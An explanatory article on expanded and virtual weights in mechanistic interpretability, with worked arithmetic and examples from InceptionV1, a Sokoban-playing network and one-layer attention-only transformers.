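# Expanded and virtual weights: reading connections between distant layers of a neural network

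## How weights combine across layers

Expanded weights and virtual weights are numbers that describe how strongly one part of a neural network acts on another part several layers later. A trained network stores only the strengths of its direct connections, so researchers calculate the longer-range ones by multiplying the direct ones along the route between the two parts. Researchers usually call the results expanded weights in convolutional networks, which mostly process images, and virtual weights in transformers, the design behind current language models. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

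Weights are useful to study because they stay the same for every input once training ends. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares them to the assembly instructions of a compiled program, because everything the network does follows from them but they are hard to understand in raw form. Before that paper, researchers who examined individual weights in image networks mostly kept to the first layer, whose weights apply directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels and so can be displayed as an image. A weight deep inside the network connects two quantities whose meaning nobody knows in advance. Multiplying weights along a path is one way to relate such a quantity to something more familiar, such as a pixel pattern or a word.

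### The parts of a network

A neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each number arriving at the neuron by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple function. For a positive input, a positive weight raises the sum and a negative weight lowers it. The most common simple function in image networks is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A weight matrix collects all the weights between two layers in a grid, with one row for each receiving neuron and one column for each sending neuron. Most neurons also add a constant called a bias to the sum. The arithmetic below leaves biases out because an extra input that always equals one does the same job, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

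A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position of an image. Its output consists of channels, each holding the activations of one detector (for edges at a certain angle, say) across all positions. Researchers often call a whole channel a neuron. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel.

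Transformers work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token, and every layer adds its output to the stream. Researchers say a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output.

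Layers come in two types. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works within one position. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix to get a row of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by an output matrix to return to the stream. An attention layer moves information between positions through several attention heads working in parallel. Each head scores the current position against itself and the earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that add to one, and copies information from those positions in those proportions. One product of matrices, the QK circuit, determines the scores, and another, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary.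 The higher a token's logit, the higher its predicted probability of being the next token.

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents one property of the input, such as the text being in Chinese. Some features correspond to a single neuron, but many do not, because networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

### Multiplying two linear layers

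Suppose that two layers follow each other with no nonlinear function in between. The first turns an input x into h = W₁x, and the second turns h into y = W₂h. Substituting gives

y = W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x,

so that one matrix, W₂W₁, does the work of both. Vectors here are columns and matrices act from the left, which puts the earliest layer rightmost in the product. The entry that connects input j to output i is

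(W₂W₁)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (W₂)ᵢₖ (W₁)ₖⱼ,

where k runs over all the neurons in the middle. Each term of the sum is one path: the weight from j into neuron k, times the weight from k on to i.

In a small example, an input x connects to two hidden neurons, a with weight 2 and b with weight −1, which connect to the output with weights 3 and 1. The path through a contributes 3·2 = 6 and the path through b contributes 1·(−1) = −1, so the product of the two layers' weight matrices is 6 − 1 = 5. If the network is linear, raising x by one raises the output by 5, whatever the value of x.

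Longer chains work the same way but contain many more paths. With three matrices and 100 neurons in each of the two middle layers, each entry of the product is a sum over 10,000 paths. A reader cannot tell from the total whether it came from a few strong paths or thousands of weak ones, or how much of the sum cancelled. For convolutions, the sum also runs over positions, so the combined grid of weights is wider than the original grids. For example, two 3 by 3 convolutions combine into one 5 by 5 convolution.

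### Passing through layers and adding to a stream

In a plain convolutional network, information from layer 1 can reach layer 4 only through layers 2 and 3. An expanded weight between distant layers therefore has a factor for every layer on the way, with a nonlinear function between consecutive factors.

Transformers are different because their layers add to the stream and do not replace it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the update in simplified form as

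r_next = r + Attention(r) + MLP(r),

where r is the stream. Written out over many layers, the stream that enters layer 10 is the embedding plus the outputs of layers 1 to 9. When layer 10 multiplies this sum by its input matrix W_I, it multiplies every term separately. If layer 1 produced its output by multiplying some internal activations by an output matrix W_O, then its direct contribution to layer 10 is W_I W_O times those activations. Elhage and colleagues named the product W_I W_O a virtual weight. It has two factors no matter how many layers lie in between, and it exists for every pair of layers: a stack of 50 layers has 49 adjacent pairs but 1,225 pairs in all.

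The virtual weight between two neurons in different MLP layers is a single number. Each MLP neuron writes one column of its layer's output matrix to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation (*From Detection to Refusal*, 2026). Each later neuron has one row of input weights, and the virtual weight is the dot product of the column and the row. For example, if a neuron in layer 1 has the output column (2, 1, 0) in a stream of three entries and a neuron in layer 10 has the input weights (1, 1, 5), the virtual weight is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. With input weights (1, −2, 5), it would be 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and the later neuron would pick up nothing directly from the earlier one, even though both use the same entries of the stream.

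According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream is hard to interpret by direct inspection because its individual entries have no fixed meaning. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The virtual weight stays the same, because the rotation enters W_O and its inverse enters W_I, and the two cancel in the product. Virtual weights also separate contributions that the stream holds only as a sum. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its entries by about a hundred to one.

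A virtual weight covers only the direct route between two layers, and layers in between may respond to the same information and change what arrives. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads erase information by reading it from the stream and writing back its negative. Most transformers also apply layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. The fixed part of this step can be folded into the neighbouring matrix, but the scale depends on the input. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that virtual weights in such models hold only up to an input-dependent rescaling. Combining layer outputs as a plain sum is also a design choice. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examines a newer architecture, Attention Residuals, in which each layer combines the earlier outputs in learned proportions,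 so a direct connection carries an extra factor.

### Three ways to treat a nonlinear step

With ReLUs back on the hidden neurons a and b, a has the activation 2x when x is positive, and b is zero because its input is −x. The output is then 3·2x = 6x. When x is negative, a is zero and b has the activation −x, which is positive, so the output is −x. The true slope is therefore 6 for positive x and −1 for negative x, and the product of 5 matches neither. At x = −1, using the product as the slope gives −5, which has the wrong sign, since the network's output is 1.

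The product can even be zero when x affects the output. If the output weights are changed from 3 and 1 to 1 and 2, the product becomes 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0, but the network with ReLUs outputs 2|x|.

When a path between layers crosses a nonlinear step, researchers replace the step with a linear one, freeze it at its value on one input, or end the path there.

Replacement gives a single number for all inputs. Voss and colleagues compute expanded weights by taking gradients through a network after removing each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one. In the example, removing the ReLUs gives 5. For inputs spread evenly around zero, the line that best fits a ReLU has a slope of one half, which would give 2.5. The choice makes little difference when comparing connections across the same layer, since it halves every path through that layer. Neither number matches the true behaviour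 in the example. Replacement loses any dependence on context, so it adds together paths that may never be active at the same time.

Freezing means running the network on one input, recording what each nonlinear step did, and holding that fixed. At x = 1, the ReLU at a passes its input unchanged and the ReLU at b outputs 0, so the frozen network multiplies by 1 at a and by 0 at b. The frozen slope is 3·1·2 + 1·0·(−1) = 6, which is exact for every positive x. It fails when a new input switches a ReLU on or off. At x = −1, for example, the frozen network wrongly predicts −6.

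In transformers, researchers usually freeze attention. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, first to record the attention patterns of all heads and then with those patterns imposed. In a model made only of attention layers, and ignoring normalization, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Freezing attention shows what a head moved between positions, but not why it attended where it did.

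Ending the path is the cautious option. In the small network, this gives four separate, exact weights, 2, −1, 3 and 1, with a and b as endpoints, but no number for the link from x to the output. Tan and colleagues handle transformers this way. They keep the softmax (the function that turns attention scores into proportions) and the MLP's nonlinear function inside the components, so virtual weights cover only the part of the residual stream between one component's output and the next one's input. Explaining a longer chain then requires working out what the neurons at the endpoints respond to, which Elhage and colleagues found much harder for MLP neurons than for attention heads.

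Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) combine these treatments in *Circuit Tracing*. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization scale factors on one prompt, and replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which are wide substitutes trained to reproduce the layers' outputs. Paths in their method end at the transcoders' features, each of which keeps its own nonlinear threshold.

### Weights, activations, gradients and attributions

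Weights are easy to confuse with activations, gradients and attributions. A weight is part of the network and is the same for every input. An activation is the value a neuron takes on one input. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes with another near one input. An attribution is the share of a result that comes from a particular source on one input. Ameisen and colleagues compute it as the source's activation times the weight from source to target, A = a·w. The numbers below are for the small network with ReLUs and its original weights.

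| Quantity | Input x = 2 | Input x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a and b to the output | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Activations of a and b | 4 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Output | 12 | 2 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to x | 6 | −1 |
| Attributions of the output to a and b | 12 and 0 | 0 and 2 |

Only the weights are the same for every input. The attributions in each column add up to the output, so they explain a single case well, but the column for x = 2 doesn't show that b matters to the network at all. The weight of 1 from b shows that a connection exists, but not how often b is active. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, large virtual weights can connect components that never interact on real text.

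The distinction between a weight and a gradient depends on how the nonlinear steps are treated. Replacing every such step with a fixed linear one makes the gradient the same for all inputs and equal to the product of the matrices, which is why Voss and colleagues can use ordinary gradient software to compute expanded weights. If the steps are instead frozen as they behave on one input, the gradient applies only to that input. Ameisen and colleagues call the resulting numbers virtual weights too, although some of their paths run through attention patterns recorded on a single prompt, so the weight between the same two features can differ on another prompt.

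## InceptionV1: weights multiplied through several convolutions

Much of the early work with expanded weights used InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. *Summit* (2019) reports that the network's top five guesses include the correct class 89.5% of the time on ImageNet, a dataset of over 1.2 million images. The network begins with three convolutional layers named conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine "inception modules" follow, each a group of parallel convolutions, with names such as mixed3a and mixed3b. A neuron's name is its layer plus its channel number, so mixed3b 208 is channel 208 of the fifth layer.

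The examples below come from the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted these neurons into families of similar detectors, such as those for edges, curves or colour contrasts. They regard some families as real and others as categories of convenience.

### Computing an expanded weight from a gradient

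Voss and colleagues choose a later neuron and an earlier one, remove or linearize the nonlinear operations between them, and take the gradient of the later neuron with respect to the earlier one. The result is a small map with one number for each relative position.

The gradient equals the product of the weights because nothing else is left in the network. Suppose a first convolution A turns the input channels x into middle channels h, and a second convolution B turns those into the output y:

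hₖ(q) = Σ Aₖⱼ(t) xⱼ(q + t), summed over j and t,

yᵢ(p) = Σ Bᵢₖ(s) hₖ(p + s), summed over k and s.

Here p and q are positions in the image, and s and t are offsets within each grid of weights. Input channel j at a distance u from p can reach the output through any middle channel and any pair of offsets that add up to u. Substituting the first line into the second and differentiating gives

∂yᵢ(p) / ∂xⱼ(p + u) = Σ Bᵢₖ(s) Aₖⱼ(t), summed over all k and all s + t = u.

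The right-hand side contains no activations, so the result is the same for every input image. For fixed i and j, the values at different u form the map. The map is positive where activity in channel j excites neuron i and negative where it inhibits the neuron.

In one dimension, with one channel per layer, let A be (1, 2, 1), which blurs its input, and let B be (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts the left neighbour from the right one. The expanded weights are (−1, −2, 0, 2, 1). For example, the value for u = 1 is 0·1 + 1·2 = 2. Together, the two layers subtract a wider area on the left from a wider area on the right, which is harder to see from either set of weights alone.

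One gradient computation returns the maps for all the channels of the earlier layer. Voss and colleagues add that the user doesn't need to know how a model stores its weights, which helps with unfamiliar models.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window, also needs a linear substitute. When a branch of a module has max pooling followed by a 1 by 1 convolution, Olah and colleagues copy the convolution's weights across the whole pooling window, which amounts to replacing the maximum with a sum.

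Multiplying the weights together leaves out the network's nonlinear operations, and without them the network would classify images badly. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), which uses the same approach, acknowledges that it is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior" but defends it as a guide to counterfactual influence, meaning the effect a neuron would have on later layers if the neurons in between had fired.

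### Labelling the two neurons

A map shows where one channel excites or inhibits another, but not what either channel detects. Voss and colleagues therefore label each neuron with a feature visualization, an image made by optimizing random noise until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. They compare this to reverse-engineering a program, where one has to name the variables to understand the code. They display the maps with the largest weights next to the images for the neurons involved.

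The same technique can label a set of weights. Each position in a neuron's grid has one weight per input channel, and a feature visualization of the channels combined with those weights shows what the position responds to. For a car-detecting neuron, Voss and colleagues' visualizations showed windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. This works less well if one position responds to several very different things, because a single image can't show them all.

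*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) objects that feature visualizations can themselves be hard to interpret, so the method only moves the problem from weights to features. This criticism is fair when a neuron is labeled from its visualization alone, but researchers have other evidence for some neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also collected the training images that activated each neuron most, and measured the neurons' responses to artificial patterns with different angles and textures. Olah and colleagues treat a feature visualization as a name for a neuron, without claiming that it captures everything the neuron does.

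### A detector for centres without colour

Voss and colleagues use mixed3b 208, a "black and white center detector", to show what multiplying the weights adds. They first show the neuron's direct inputs, placing the five with the strongest weights next to it with their maps. These inputs include several mixed3a neurons that distinguish black and white from colour, which mixed3b 208 combines.

It isn't obvious how these inputs detect a lack of colour. Olah and colleagues found that colour detectors before mixed3a compare a colour with its near opposite, such as blue with yellow, while some neurons in mixed3a compare colour with its absence. Almost all the large weights of the black-and-white detector they examined are negative, and it fires roughly when none of a long list of colour features is present.

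The expanded weights from conv2d2 to mixed3b 208 combine both steps. Voss and colleagues show the 18 largest, from which we can see that the neuron responds to an absence of colour in the centre. The sign of each path's contribution comes from multiplying the weights along it. For example, if a colour neuron has a weight of −2 into a black-and-white detector, and that detector has a weight of 3 into the centre of mixed3b 208, the path contributes −6 at the centre. Paths through other black-and-white detectors also contribute negative numbers there, which add up to a larger negative weight.

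The product of the weights overstates the combined effect of colours. For example, a simplified black-and-white detector could compute ReLU(1 − r − b), where r and b are the activations of a red and a blue feature. It outputs 1 when neither colour is present. When r is 1, it outputs 0, and adding blue changes nothing. But its expanded weights are −1 for red and −1 for blue, whatever else is in the image.

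The direction of the effect is still right because ReLUs and max pooling can only let a path through or block it, depending on the image. If all the paths from a colour neuron to a later neuron have negative products, no image can make the colour neuron's true influence positive, or larger in magnitude than the expanded weight, which counts every path as open. Both guarantees fail if some paths are positive and others negative.

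### Skipping bottlenecks

Researchers also use expanded weights for connections that look like a single layer. Several branches of an inception module contain a bottleneck, a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels before a larger convolution. For example, a 5 by 5 convolution from 192 channels to 32 needs 153,600 weights. Reducing the 192 channels to 16 first cuts the total to 15,872.

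The few channels in a bottleneck carry a lot of information, so each often responds to several unrelated things, and labelling it helps little. Voss and colleagues therefore multiply through the bottleneck and look at the connection to the wider layer before it. They consider this a particularly important use of expanded weights. Olah and colleagues do the same for the 5 by 5 branches of mixed3a and mixed3b. They treat the two convolutions as one large weight matrix factored into two thin ones, even though there is a ReLU between them. Many weight diagrams of InceptionV1 that appear to show direct connections therefore show expanded weights, which leave out the ReLU's effect.

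### Grouping the weights

Multiplying the weights doesn't reduce the number of maps, and a neuron can have hundreds. Voss and colleagues usually look at the largest weights and admit that they don't know how much of the story lies in the long tail of small ones. They also group the weights with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers with a few patterns. With two patterns, the weight from channel j at position u becomes

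W(u, j) ≈ s₁(u) c₁(j) + s₂(u) c₂(j).

Each c lists how much every channel takes part in a pattern, and each s is a map of where the pattern excites or inhibits. In the one-sided version these researchers use, the numbers in c can't be negative, but those in s can.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* used expanded weights to study a family of 15 neurons in mixed3a. These neurons fire where a finely textured, high-frequency area borders a smooth, low-frequency one, as when a hummingbird's feathers stand out against a blurred background. Among the conv2d2 channels with the strongest weights to one of these neurons, mixed3a 110, some excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, and others do the opposite.

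Factoring the weights of six of these detectors separated the channels into the same two groups. One group responds to high-frequency textures, and its five leading channels have amounts between 0.55 and 0.93. The other responds to low frequencies, with amounts between 0.34 and 0.44. Going back one more layer, to conv2d1, produced two similar groups. Each detector places the two groups on opposite sides, at its own angle.

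The factors could have been accidents of the method, so the researchers tested them with artificial textures. Both factors responded to frequency and mostly ignored angle. The factors could also have come from the bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a, whose few channels already work much like factors. However, networks without this bottleneck gave similar pairs of factors, and the researchers show results for AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a version of ResNet.

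Some neurons don't fit the two groups as expected. Neuron conv2d2 181 already detects a contrast between two textures, so its map to mixed3a 70 should have a positive stripe down the middle, but the map looks like that of an ordinary high-frequency channel.

Grouping also has drawbacks. According to Voss and colleagues, a pattern can be harder to understand than a neuron, and it no longer lines up with the points where the network applies its nonlinear functions. Factoring each neuron separately also describes each one in different terms, which makes it harder to combine the descriptions into an account of the whole network.

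Over several layers, the maps tend to become smooth and rounded. Voss and colleagues show examples between conv2d1 and mixed3b 268, compare the shapes to electron orbitals, and say they did not pick unusual cases. They don't know how to interpret the shapes but suspect there is rich spatial structure at the scale of several layers. Some of the smoothness may come from the multiplication itself. For example, three successive layers with the flat weights (1, 1, 1) combine into the rounded hump (1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1).

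### Boundary detectors and cancelling paths

High-low frequency detectors mainly serve to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest overall weights from them, eight help detect boundaries. A boundary detector has to work whether the textured object is on the left or the right, so mixed3b 345, which detects vertical boundaries, receives strong positive weights from high-low frequency detectors for both cases.

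These two kinds of detector have opposite inputs. Let d be the amount of fine texture on the left minus the amount on the right. One detector computes ReLU(d), the other ReLU(−d), and the boundary detector adds them:

ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) = |d|.

Without the ReLUs, the first path has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, so the expanded weight is 1 − 1 = 0. But the real output does depend on d: as d increases, the output falls while d is negative and rises once d is positive. Giving each ReLU a slope of one half still produces an expanded weight of zero, because it halves both path weights and they cancel as before.

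If d is split into its two sides, with texture L on the left and texture R on the right, the boundary detector computes |L − R|.

| Texture on the left (L) | Texture on the right (R) | Boundary detector | Effect of raising L by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | +1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The expanded weights from L and R are both zero. A reader of the map would conclude that texture has no effect on this neuron, although in this example the neuron depends only on texture.

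Voss and colleagues found that the InceptionV1 neuron conv2d2 89 is among the channels with the strongest weights to the high-low frequency detectors. The weight maps show a strong influence from conv2d2 89 to the detectors and from the detectors to mixed3b 345, but this influence largely disappears in the expanded weights from conv2d2 89 to mixed3b 345.

No linear substitute would fix this, because a linear function that gives the same output for d and −d must give zero for both. A neuron that responds equally to a change and its opposite therefore can't have a useful linear description in terms of that change.

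Such neurons are common in early vision. The first layer of InceptionV1 consists largely of Gabor filters, which detect edges at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues report that these filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. Neurons in conv2d1 combine both members of a pair to detect an edge regardless of which side is dark, so the expanded weights from the pixels to such a neuron should largely cancel. Similarly, boundary detectors respond to colour changes mostly regardless of their direction.

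Partial cancellation is harder to notice than perfect cancellation, which leaves a suspicious zero. If two paths have weights of 1 and −0.8, the expanded weight is 0.2, which looks like a weak connection. Adding up the positive and negative paths separately would reveal the difference, giving 1 and −0.8 here. In a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, the true gradient always lies between these two totals.

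### Alternatives to a single number

Voss and colleagues suggest three techniques for cases like this but don't try them in the article. One is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between the two neurons. For L in the example this is 1, which proves that L can excite the boundary detector. Showing that L can also inhibit it requires finding the smallest gradient, which is −1. Finding these extremes means searching over all possible images, and the image that produces one may look nothing like a photograph. The extremes also don't show how often the connection matters.

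Taking the gradient on one chosen image is much easier, but the result holds only near that image. If the image has texture on the left, the gradient shows only that L excites the neuron, so looking at that image alone would miss half of the neuron's behavior.

*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) used a related method for single images. It mapped how much each part of an earlier layer contributed to mixed3b 379, a curve detector, and added up the positive and negative contributions separately. Plain patches of colour produced almost nothing of either kind. Other images produced a lot of both, for instance when one curve excited the neuron and another curve elsewhere inhibited it. A single total could make these two kinds of image look alike. In some images, the excitation and inhibition came from the same region, so the maps gave little help in telling what caused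 each.

The remaining suggestion is to collect the gradients on many images and factor them into typical cases. In the example, the gradient with respect to L and R is (1, −1) for some images and (−1, 1) for others. If both are equally common, their average is (0, 0), but a factorization that allows only positive amounts of each case separates them. This method comes closest to describing what a boundary detector does. It requires a set of images and a choice of how many cases to look for, and it can miss a case that is rare in the set. It also replaces the single map for a pair of neurons with several, each of which needs a label saying when it applies.

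### Rebuilding the curve detectors

An interpretation of a network's weights is more convincing if people can use it to build something. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied the neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves and built their own version by hand. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters in the original circuit combine into rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into curves. At each step, a neuron has positive weights along the tangent of the shape it detects.

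The circuit has about 50,000 parameters but only a few kinds of neuron. The ten curve detectors are nearly copies of one another at different angles, and so are many of the neurons they depend on. Shah estimates that this reduces what one has to understand by a factor of about 50. One of the researchers then set the weights of an artificial circuit without looking at the original weights. Its neurons responded much like the natural ones to artificial curves of various sizes and angles, but worked less well with colours and textures.

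The reconstruction is good evidence that the researchers understood how the network detects the shape of a curve. It is weaker evidence for expanded weights, because most of the account concerns one layer at a time. But Voss and colleagues mention that the earlier articles on InceptionV1 implicitly used their methods, including multiplying weights through bottlenecks.

The ten neurons are also an incomplete list of curve detectors. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features detect curves at angles that no single neuron covers. Expanded weights to such a feature are as easy to compute as those to a neuron, because the gradient of a weighted sum of neurons is the weighted sum of their gradients. A researcher who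 computes them only for neurons will miss the connections to these curve features.

### An exact product in a Sokoban player

Sometimes part of a path through a network has no nonlinear steps, and the product of the weights along that part is then exact. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a convolutional network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's input is a small colour image of the board. Two 4 by 4 convolutions process the image, and three recurrent layers, which keep a memory from one step to the next, use the result to choose a move. Gates in these layers control how the memory changes, and a 3 by 3 convolution connects the processed image to each gate.

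There is no nonlinear function between these three convolutions. Writing the first two as E₁ and E₂, with biases b₁ and b₂, and the third as G, the input to a gate from the image x is

G(E₂(E₁x + b₁) + b₂) = (GE₂E₁)x + G(E₂b₁ + b₂).

The product GE₂E₁ is a single 9 by 9 grid of weights from the colours of the board to the gate. It is exact except near the edges, and it covers the path only up to the gate's nonlinear function.

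Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights because they can't be interpreted separately. The channels between E₁ and E₂ have no fixed meaning, like the entries of a transformer's residual stream. The product connects the colours of the board to a channel whose role they had already worked out, so both of its ends can be interpreted.

That role is to store a plan. In path channels, a high activation on a square means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a certain direction. The combined grids show how the network starts a plan. For the box-movement channels, they activate squares ahead of the player and the boxes in the channel's direction, and squares behind the targets. The plan can then grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the two parts meet.

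To test the channels' roles, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute only what it could from the latest view of the board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%. The researchers also changed the activations of the box-movement channels to make the player switch to a move they had chosen, which worked in 86.3% of attempts. Changing the channels that represent the player's own movements worked in 53.2%, partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. These results support the labels at one end of the combined grids but don't test the grids themselves.

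Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights between path channels one step at a time, without multiplying them across steps, to see how a plan grows after it has started. These weights extend a path by one square in the channel's direction, with weaker connections for turning a corner. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 let the network solve a puzzle on a 40 by 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. The researchers found similar weights in four more networks they trained separately.

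## A one-layer attention-only transformer read as tables of tokens

Expanded weights in InceptionV1 are hard to read because every layer applies a nonlinear function and both ends of the weights need labels. Elhage and colleagues avoided most of these problems by starting with transformers that have one attention layer and no MLP layers. These models take in tokens and output predictions about tokens, so a matrix that spans the whole model has readable tokens at both ends. The only important nonlinear step left is the softmax inside each attention head.

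Their typical model has 12 heads, a residual stream of 768 entries and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It can take in up to 2,048 tokens at once.

### The direct path

A model with no layers at all is a useful starting point, because it only embeds the current token and unembeds it again. Let t be a column of 50,000 numbers, all zero except for a one at the current token's place. Multiplying t by the embedding matrix W_E picks out the token's embedding, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns that into logits:

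T = W_U W_E t.

The product W_U W_E is a table with a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token. A model with only this table has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can learn is bigram statistics, meaning how likely each token is to follow the current one.

Every larger transformer contains the same product, which describes the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding. In those models, it accounts for patterns that the other parts don't. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", which no general rule of grammar would predict, and Elhage and colleagues find that the direct path often handles such pairs.

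### One term for each path

At position i, attention head h takes the embedding of each token up to i, compresses it to 64 numbers with a matrix W_V, averages the results in the proportions Aᵢⱼ, and expands the average back to 768 numbers with a matrix W_O. The averaging mixes positions, while W_V and W_O treat every position alike, so the two matrices can merge into one, W_OV = W_O W_V. The logits at position i are then

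Tᵢ = W_U (W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ),

where h runs over the heads and j over the positions up to i. Multiplying out the bracket gives

Tᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ.

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route through the model. Here the routes are the direct path and 12 paths through heads.

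The matrix W_U W_OV W_E is the head's OV circuit written in terms of tokens. The entry in column a and row c is the amount the head adds to the logit of c when it gives all its attention to a. If a gets half the attention, it contributes half that amount.

### Where the proportions come from

To set the proportions, the head computes a query from the current token and a key from every token it could attend to. The score is the dot product of the two:

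sᵢⱼ = (W_Q W_E tᵢ)ᵀ (W_K W_E tⱼ) = tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) tⱼ, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

The matrix in the last bracket is the QK circuit, a second table of tokens against tokens. It has a row for each current token, called the destination, and a column for each token the head might attend to, called the source. The softmax then turns the scores into proportions:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

Adding 10 to every score in a row doesn't change the attention weights, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax grow by the same factor. So scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, and Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to put the rows on a common scale.

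The QK table also leaves out position. The models add a position signal to each vector just before computing queries and keys, so the full score has further terms that involve positions. A few heads, such as one that attends to the current or previous token, depend mostly on these terms. The OV table needs no correction because the position signal isn't added to the values. Layer normalization before the attention layer isn't a problem here either, because the layer's only inputs are token embeddings, which one can normalize in advance.

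### Freezing the attention patterns

Freezing attention turns every Aᵢⱼ in the path expansion into a fixed number. The logits are then a sum of fixed matrices times the columns tⱼ, so they are linear in the tokens.

For example, suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the token "Ralph", and the OV table has an entry of 5 from "Ralph" to "Ralph". The head then adds 0.8·5 = 4 to the logit of "Ralph". If someone replaces "Ralph" in the text with "Mary", the frozen model still gives that position 80% of the attention but uses the OV table's column for "Mary". The real model would compute a new score for "Mary" and might give it only 10%. All the frozen model's errors on new text come from such changes in the attention patterns.

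Elhage and colleagues treat the two tables separately because the effect of attending to a token, which the OV table gives, doesn't depend on which token attends to it.

### The size of the tables

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Twelve heads with two tables each, plus the direct path, make 25 tables and over 60 billion entries. Each head has fewer than 200,000 weights of its own and passes everything it copies from a token through 64 numbers, so the entries can't all be independent.

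Elhage and colleagues compare the result to a giant linear regression or a large database. They think the algorithm is no longer mysterious, but there are too many entries for anyone to hold in mind. They also warn that a weight of zero can mislead, since a head may ignore a token because another head already handles it.

### What the tables contain

Elhage and colleagues read the tables together by picking a source token, then finding the destination tokens with the highest scores for it in the QK table and the output tokens with the largest entries for it in the OV table. A source, destination and output chosen this way form a skip-trigram, written "source … destination output". The head makes the output more likely when the source appeared anywhere earlier and the destination is the current token.

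Some skip-trigrams need outside knowledge to make sense. In "Israel … K nes", the last two tokens are the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Others reflect how the tokenizer splits words. The name "Ralph" is a single token when it has a space before it, but splits into "R" and "alph" when it comes first in a paragraph or right after an opening quotation mark. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

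Most of the large entries shown are for copying, where a source token raises its own logit. The QK table limits copying to places where the token would be plausible. For example, one head copies "lambda" after a dollar sign and a backslash, which is how the letter is written in the typesetting language LaTeX.

The same kind of search works in a one-layer model that also has an MLP layer, provided the MLP has a suitable form, such as one that multiplies pairs of inputs together. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) examined a model of this kind trained on simple children's stories. For one head, 99 of the 100 skip-trigrams with the largest weights for predicting a quotation mark have a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" as the source and a comma or colon as the destination. This shows that the largest weights make sense, but not how much of the model's behaviour they account for.

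### A test for copying

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying without reading billions of table entries. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if multiplying it by M only rescales it, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. For an OV table, v is a weighted mixture of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to this mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. Such a mixture might contain the different capitalizations of one word. It can also have positive and negative parts, such as plural and singular words, where attending to one group raises the logits of that group and lowers those of the other.

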